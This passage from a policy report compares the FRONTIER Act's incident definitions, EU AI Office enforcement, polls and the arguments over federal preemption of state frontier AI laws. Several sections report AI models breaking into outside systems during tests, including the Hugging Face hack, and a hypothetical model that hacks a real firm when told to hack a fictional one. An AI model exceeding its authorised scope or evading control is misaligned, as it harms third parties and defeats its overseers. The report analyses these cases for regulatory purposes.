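- without meaningful human oversight or intervention, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal activity. It also excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than another foundation model, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office gives the threshold as "50+", but an incident that killed exactly 50 people would not meet the bill's threshold.

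Three invented cases show what the definition does.

**An attack on hospitals.** Criminals use a frontier model to attack several hospitals, and 60 patients are seriously injured when equipment fails. That is enough injuries for the case to count, so the outcome depends on what the model did. If it wrote new malicious software for the criminals, it probably helped develop a cyber weapon, although the bill does not define that term. If it ran the attack unsupervised, the case counts as a cyberattack. If it only repeated instructions that anyone could find online, the case would probably not count, however many people were hurt. Lawyers might also dispute whether attacks on different days were a single incident.

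If the attack counts as a reportable incident, the developer must report it to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If more lives are in imminent danger, the developer must alert law enforcement within 24 hours. The Commerce Secretary could restrict the model if the danger continued, and federal or state prosecutors could charge the criminals. The state frontier laws might not apply to this attack if people directed it, because those laws cover cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

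Suppose a model breaks into an outside firm during a test and does $3 million of damage, but nobody is hurt. This is not a catastrophe under FRONTIER, because there are no injuries and the damage is 0.3% of the bill's financial threshold. The developer must still report the incident if it was a loss of control, for which the bill sets no minimum harm. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer might argue that a model told to hack a fictional company was following instructions when it hacked a real one.

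The Under Secretary could order a new assessment if the developer was in the top tier, and the victim could sue under ordinary law. The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order only after concluding that the model posed an imminent risk of something far worse. The reporting deadline also has a gap, because Anthropic found its break-ins by searching old test records, and a company that never searched would have nothing to report.

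**A chatbot is linked to 60 deaths** in separate incidents over two years. That is more deaths than in the other two cases combined, but this case doesn't count because the deaths didn't come from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that June's draft had left out the single-incident requirement. Even without that requirement, the case probably wouldn't count, because encouraging someone to harm himself does not clearly match anything on the list.

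The developer would therefore not have to report the deaths to the Under Secretary, and the Secretary could not issue an emergency order because of them. State attorneys general could sue under consumer protection law, and families could seek damages. The bill also expressly lets states protect minors from content that promotes self-harm. But the July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and a court might apply that ban to a state rule on reporting suicides by adults.

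Congress could bring the third case under federal oversight without creating another agency. It could count deaths from separate cases together over two years and add harmful manipulation to the list. The same Under Secretary would then oversee chatbots, but an office staffed with weapons and hacking specialists would also need people who understand suicide.

### The European Union's division of authority

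The European Union divides oversight mainly by what the overseer examines. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems within their borders, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If a Spanish employer uses AI to choose applicants, Spanish authorities oversee that system, and the AI Office oversees the developer of the general-purpose model behind it. But the EU's AI Act also gives the AI Office powers over a product such as ChatGPT when the same company makes both the product and the model.

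Companies with the most advanced models must address large-scale risks from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. One office therefore deals with parts of all three kinds of risk. It could at least ask whether the chatbot in the third case is an example of manipulation, whereas FRONTIER's definition would exclude the chatbot.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models, require companies to reduce risks and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Office can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’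 enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with companies as the preferred first step.

So far the office has mostly asked for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), to more than 30 recipients (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The requests covered security, safety and copyright. In September a Commission spokesman warned that Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

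The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became an early test of the EU AI Office's authority. The office asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. Legal experts dispute whether the EU AI Act applies, partly because most of the agents in the Hugging Face hack ran on an unreleased model, and the act mainly covers models that companies have put on the European market.

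Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Uuk mentions no fine or recall. He also describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

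National oversight of uses is further behind. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, to December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the rules will apply from August 2028. A ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes will apply sooner, from 2 December 2026. The European arrangement shows that a government can divide oversight without choosing one risk, but four months of letters provide little evidence about whether the division makes people safer.

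### Where the link fails

One model can cause all three kinds of harm. The model that helps a criminal find a flaw in a hospital's software may also power a teenager's chatbot and an agent that breaks out of a test. If each risk had its own overseer, all three would want many of the same records. They might also want conflicting changes. An overseer worried about delusions might want the model to resist its user more often, while one worried about loss of control might want it to accept human correction more readily. A developer could probably satisfy both by training the model to treat users differently from the people responsible for its safety. The two overseers would still need to talk to each other.

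Investigators may not know at first whether a person directed an attack, so it makes sense for one office to receive all serious incident reports and pass them on to whichever body takes over.

Even people who agree about the main danger may trust different overseers. Senator Budd and the NSA's supporters both take cyberattacks seriously, but Budd wants a civilian body to publish its tests. Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's founders fear losing control of AI, but they disagree about whether cautious people should help build frontier models.

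Trust in government can also change without any change in the risks. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. The most likely reason is that a Republican was president. Someone choosing an overseer for the next twenty years should therefore ask how it would work under a president they dislike.

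### What the public wants

Polls rank AI risks differently depending on the options they list. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose their two greatest concerns. Safety and security came first with 44%, ahead of the economy and society with 35% each. But the safety and security category combined cyberattacks, scams and weapons with AI threatening humanity, so the poll can't separate misuse from loss of control. The poll also split social harms between the other two categories. Navigator, a progressive polling project, usually interviews about 1,000 registered voters, according to its *Navigator Update 05.07.2026* (2026).

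Social harms drew more concern in other surveys. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% feared job losses and 56% feared becoming dependent on AI for thinking. For its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults in June and July what impact AI would have over ten years. Of these, 69% expected a negative effect on privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. Neither this poll nor its spring version covered weapons or loss of control, so these results don't show that people consider those dangers less important.

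Answers about who should be in charge depend even more on the question asked. The table includes two Fox News polls. Fox News reported one, from December 2025, and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes the other.

| Poll | Sample | What people were asked | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Voters | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
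| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | Whether "the federal government" or "state governments" should "take the lead on regulating" AI | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
| Balara, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | How much responsibility each should have | "A great deal": tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, states 39% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Usually about 1,000 registered voters | Which three bodies they most trust to regulate AI | Independent experts 48%, new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, international organisation 21%, none 17% |

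Support for the states ranges from 15% to 39%, probably more because the polls offered different answer choices than because people changed their minds. The tech industry came first in both Fox polls, but people can hold companies responsible for safety without wanting them to supervise themselves. Only 15% of the people in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about building and using AI, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

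There is much more agreement that somebody should do more. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76% of 2,980 Americans surveyed in October thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 68% of Republicans. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports another poll, which found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

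Many people have no opinion on who should judge whether a particular model is safe. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* asked adults whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine this. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, while 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. A better test of whether people's choice of risk is linked to their choice of overseer would ask the same people about both, then compare the overseers chosen by those who ranked cyberattacks first and those who ranked job losses first.

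## Should federal rules replace state rules?

If Congress creates a federal regulator, it has to decide what happens to the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed. It can override them, leave them alone, or keep only the parts stricter than the federal rules.

### The case for a single national rule

Because a developer usually trains one model for every state, a state rule on training tends to become a rule for the whole country. Where states differ, the developer has to meet the strictest version of each requirement. Texans then live with a choice made by California legislators they cannot vote out. The June draft of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) makes a similar argument in its findings, which call model development a matter of "national economic significance" that requires uniform federal oversight.

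Supporters also worry about conflicting duties. In the strict sense, two laws conflict only if no company can obey both. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and California's 15-day deadline don't conflict, because a company can meet both by reporting to both states within 72 hours. The three frontier laws share a template, and a company can meet the main duties of all three.

A company could comply with conflicting state laws by following each one for users in that state. For example, one state might require a chatbot company to tell parents when a teenager mentions suicide, while another forbids it to share the conversation without the teenager's consent. A company would be unable to comply only if two states made incompatible demands on the training of the same model.

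Competition with China is a better argument for light rules than for federal ones. Trump called in November 2025 for a single national standard to replace 50 sets of state rules (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Developers who spend less time on paperwork can spend more on research, but federal rules aren't necessarily lighter. Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before each release, could delay American models far longer than California's SB 53 does.

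### What compliance costs

There is no good public measurement of what state frontier laws cost, though people on both sides make confident claims about it. Developers have had almost a year under SB 53. Those that want Congress to override it have a reason to publish their costs if they are high, though they may prefer to keep them private.

The cost of complying with state laws depends more on how similar they are than on how many there are. Suppose the first state's law costs a developer $5 million a year, and each further law adds only 10% of that because the company can reuse most of its documents. If all 50 states passed such a law, the total would be $29.5 million a year, or 5.9% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and about 0.3% for one with $10 billion. If the 50 laws were completely different and each cost $5 million, the total would be $250 million a year, half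 the smaller company's revenue. These numbers are invented, but the three existing laws are much closer to the first case.

The argument from cost is more persuasive for laws on the use of AI. A mid-sized employer that uses hiring software in 20 states may have to learn 20 sets of rules on automated decisions, and it has no large legal department to help. Overriding the frontier laws would not help that employer, because those laws don't apply to it.

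### The case for keeping state laws

Bullock is most concerned about laws that states have not written yet. He expects AI's risks to grow and become harder to deny, so states will probably pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. A federal ceiling would block those laws even if Congress never updated its own rules.

Congress's pace makes that worry reasonable. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Three states, by contrast, enacted frontier AI laws in about ten months. But states can also be slow to respond to a new danger. Four months after the Hugging Face hack exposed the gap in SB 53, California's governor had made a proposal, but the state had not amended the law.

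Opponents of replacement also fear relying on a single regulator, and banking offers a precedent. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, exempted them from many state laws, including laws against predatory lending. After the financial crisis, Congress made such exemptions harder to grant. Many of the worst mortgages came from lenders the office didn't supervise, so applying state laws to national banks might not have prevented the crisis. But borrowers from the exempted banks had to depend on one federal agency to notice predatory lending.

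The June draft and FRONTIER would both let state attorneys general sue. That would help if the Commerce Department failed to enforce a good rule, but much less if the department wrote a weak one, because the attorneys general could enforce only what the rule required.

### The moratorium and the December order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Bullock points out that the bill offered essentially nothing in place of those laws. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save it by tying it to broadband funding, then negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who soon withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

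Republican leaders tried again that autumn but failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order. It told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the state laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked two federal commissions to consider rules or policies that might override state law, and asked Trump's advisers to write a bill for Congress.

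An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Constitution makes valid federal statutes supreme over conflicting state laws, but an order is not a statute. The president can use an order only to exercise powers that the Constitution or Congress has given him. SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order, and California's attorney general could still enforce it.

The president can still put pressure on states. A federal agency can override state law with a regulation if Congress has given it authority over the subject. Officials can attach conditions to grants, but only those that Congress has authorised. The Justice Department can sue, but it has to persuade a judge that the state law violates the Constitution or a federal statute. A state may give in even if the government's legal case is weak, because broadband grants are valuable and lawsuits are expensive.

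Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the Commerce Department had still not published its review of state laws, although the order's 90-day deadline had passed in March. On 20 March the White House announced a legislative framework with seven priorities, including overriding "cumbersome" state AI laws, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. Jung, who works for the think tank TechFreedom, argued in June that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved.

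Blackburn's position shows what such a compromise might require. She sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium, but by January 2026 she was proposing a bill that would override certain state laws. According to Loring's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, the bill would write Trump's order into law as part of a comprehensive set of federal rules. In 2025 Blackburn had objected to leaving people, especially children and musicians, without protection, and she was willing to limit the states once there were federal rules to replace their laws.

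### The lawsuit against Colorado

The Justice Department joined a case against a state AI law for the first time on 24 April 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI had sued Colorado two weeks earlier over SB24-205, a law on algorithmic discrimination. The law required companies to make disclosures and take precautions when they built or used AI for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring.

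The company challenged the law on several grounds, including free speech and its effects on interstate commerce, according to the online tracker *Federal court halts Colorado AI law enforcement days before June deadline*. The Justice Department (2026) argued more narrowly, relying on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, such as races or sexes, but permitted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said that laws forcing companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" were illegal.

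Three days later, a magistrate judge paused the case. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, had jointly asked him to suspend the deadlines. The order from the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) let xAI seek an injunction up to 28 days after the state adopted final rules or a replacement law. It also protected companies from enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on that request.

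Colorado's legislature then replaced the law before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the mandatory bias audits and moves the start date to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). The administration therefore got much of what it wanted without a ruling on its constitutional argument. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but Colorado's politicians had already postponed the original law once and discussed a rewrite for months.

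A victory would have had little bearing on the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. These laws require developers to disclose and manage catastrophic risks, and those duties don't depend on race or sex. The task force would need a different argument to defeat California's SB 53.

### The commerce clause after the pork case

One possible objection to state frontier AI laws, made by Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz, is that the laws burden interstate commerce too heavily. The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from elsewhere, so the ban affected farms in states such as Iowa. The Court let the ban stand, mainly because it did not favour Californian farmers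 over those in other states.

A developer challenging SB 53 would face the same difficulty, since the act applies equally to companies in San Francisco and Seattle. The justices in the pork case disagreed about when judges should weigh a law's local benefits against its burdens on other states. That disagreement might help a developer challenge a nationwide shutdown order, but courts would probably uphold the existing frontier laws.

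Congress can override these laws much more simply, by statute, whether or not they burden commerce. The states' authority therefore depends far more on the wording of the next federal bill than on the litigation task force.

### How the wording changed

The table compares the moratorium in the House's 2025 budget bill with the clauses in the two 2026 texts. The July text is *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

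| | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | July 2026 FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states could not do | Enforce most laws regulating AI models and systems | Adopt or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | Impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting |
| How long | Ten years | Three years | No end date |
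| Federal duties in return | None | Safety frameworks, incident reports, private assessments | Similar duties, with emergency orders |
| SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework | Blocked | Blocked | Probably blocked |
| Chatbot law for minors that companies can meet only through training | Blocked | Disputed | Allowed |
| Similar chatbot law for adults | Blocked | Disputed | Probably allowed |
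| State safety standard for training frontier models | Blocked | Blocked | Unclear |

Under the June draft, states would have lost their power to regulate AI development as soon as the act passed, but developers would have had up to a year to hire their first private assessor. The preemption clause and the assessment programme would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The country might therefore have had three years without state laws on development but only two years of assessments.

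FRONTIER had a similar gap. Its framework and audit duties would have begun a year after enactment, but its clause on state laws had no delay. California might have been unable to enforce SB 53's framework duty during that year, with no federal equivalent in force. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that keeps each state duty in force until the equivalent federal duty begins.

The word "new" in the July clause is also a problem. Rep. Trahan's office says the sponsors were targeting the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. But the duties in California's SB 53 have applied since January 2026, so the state could argue that they are not new. A developer would reply that the bill stops states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and that "new" means anything beyond the federal requirements. The developer would probably win, but the lawsuit could take years.

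The July text might have blocked mild state laws and allowed stronger ones. Its list of preempted subjects covers disclosure, outside checking and incident reports. A state rule that banned certain training methods outright would fall under none of these. Newsom's proposal for mandatory outside oversight would probably have been blocked, while his baseline safety standards might have survived. A court could still strike down the standards if they interfered with the federal scheme. One of the bill's exceptions protects state rules on the use of AI only if they impose no duties on developers about training or release, which suggests that the sponsors didn't want states to regulate training.

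Trahan's November revision and the SAFE and MONITOR bills avoid most of these disputes by leaving stronger state laws in place. Courts would still have to decide what counts as stronger. For example, a state law might require reports within 24 hours but cover fewer kinds of incident than the federal rule.

### How courts might read the June draft

The sponsors of the June draft didn't think it would affect many laws. Roll Call reported that Trahan's office listed a Californian law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks, and said the three frontier laws would be "federalized". The draft doesn't distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

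Bullock thought a judge would probably go further and consider what a state law does in practice, even if its text never mentions development. No existing federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating" to define what it preempts, so he compared it with other statutes. Some override every state law "relating to" a subject, which is very broad. The federal law on spam email overrides state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so a judge can start with the state law's text. Bullock placed the June wording between the two.

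His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2012. Federal law barred states from adding requirements for the operation of slaughterhouses. California had barred slaughterhouses from processing pigs that could not walk, and had also banned the sale of meat from such pigs. The state argued that a rule on sales was not a rule on slaughterhouses. The Court disagreed because the sales ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. If a state could avoid preemption that way, it could impose any requirement on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced differently.

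Suppose a state bans companies from operating companion chatbots that encourage users to harm themselves. The law regulates the operator and doesn't mention training. If the operator can comply by adding a filter that blocks dangerous replies, the law governs a product in use, which the June draft expressly left states free to regulate.

Now suppose filters catch obvious encouragement but miss a model that slowly comes to agree with a depressed user over several weeks. If only retraining can stop this, a developer would argue that the law functions as a command about development, just as the meat ban functioned as a command to slaughterhouses. Under Bullock's reading, the developer would probably win. It might not matter that the operator was a separate company that could buy a different model, because California's meat sellers could also have bought from a different slaughterhouse.

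The state would have good replies. Bullock acknowledges that the federal meat law was broader than the June draft, and that law had no similar exception for what happens after a product reaches the market. The word "specifically" also suggests that an indirect effect on training is not enough. Bullock notes a few commentators argued that the draft would override only the state frontier laws.

A law's validity could depend on the technology available at the time. A judge might rule a law invalid because no filter worked well enough, and the next year a company might release one that did. Bullock was more confident that laws would be invalid if they openly regulated development, such as a Texas ban on developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Republican-led states could therefore lose laws too.

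The July text let states keep their laws protecting minors, with no condition about training. The change reflects one of Bullock's political points, that overriding popular child safety laws made little sense in a bill that offered children no protection of its own.

### Who backs each side

Trump and Obernolte favour a national standard that limits the states, as do Andreessen Horowitz and free-market critics such as Adam Thierer. OpenAI has asked for national legislation but also wanted California to strengthen SB 53. Opponents of preemption include unions, children's groups, many state officials from both parties, and organisations worried about catastrophic risk. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption in the June draft "a generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's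 attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it because of preemption.

Some opponents became more supportive as the clause narrowed. Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI had concerns about the June draft but welcomed FRONTIER's "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Bullock had predicted that most people in AI safety would accept, or at least stop opposing, a bill that overrode only the state frontier laws and replaced them with strong federal equivalents.

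Both sides have spent money on politics. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in initial commitments. It supports a national framework and opposes what it considers a patchwork of state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that Carson had helped to found. In early June Americans for Responsible Innovation bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, days before she released the draft.

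The first group's initial commitments were at least five times Anthropic's donation, but neither figure is a total for the 2026 elections. Money on this scale may also have made legislators more cautious. Members of Congress who back preemption and state legislators who write strict laws can both expect hostile advertisements, though from opposite sides.

### Evidence that would settle the question

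Developers could resolve much of the argument about cost by publishing what they spend on staff time and outside fees to comply with each state's law. The useful number is the extra cost of complying with the second and third laws, since a company would have to pay for the first set of documents under a federal system too. An independent body such as the Government Accountability Office could collect the figures confidentially and publish averages. If each new law added only a few percent, most of the economic case for replacing the state frontier laws would disappear.

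Companies could also list the duties that conflict. For each pair, they would need to show that complying with the stricter law would break the other, or that meeting both would require two versions of a model. Congress could then override only those duties.

The benefits of state laws are harder to measure. Once New York's law is in force, officials can check whether its requirement for more detail changes what companies do. If a company fixes a serious weakness because New York asked about it, that weakness would have remained under a federal ceiling set at California's level.

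Congress could also make preemption depend on how well the federal regulator works. The Illinois act is a possible model because it gives way only to a federal system with equally strict audits. Congress could keep state laws in force until the regulator had issued its rules, licensed enough assessors and completed a first round of assessments. Developers would still get a single national system, and they would have a reason to help the regulator succeed.
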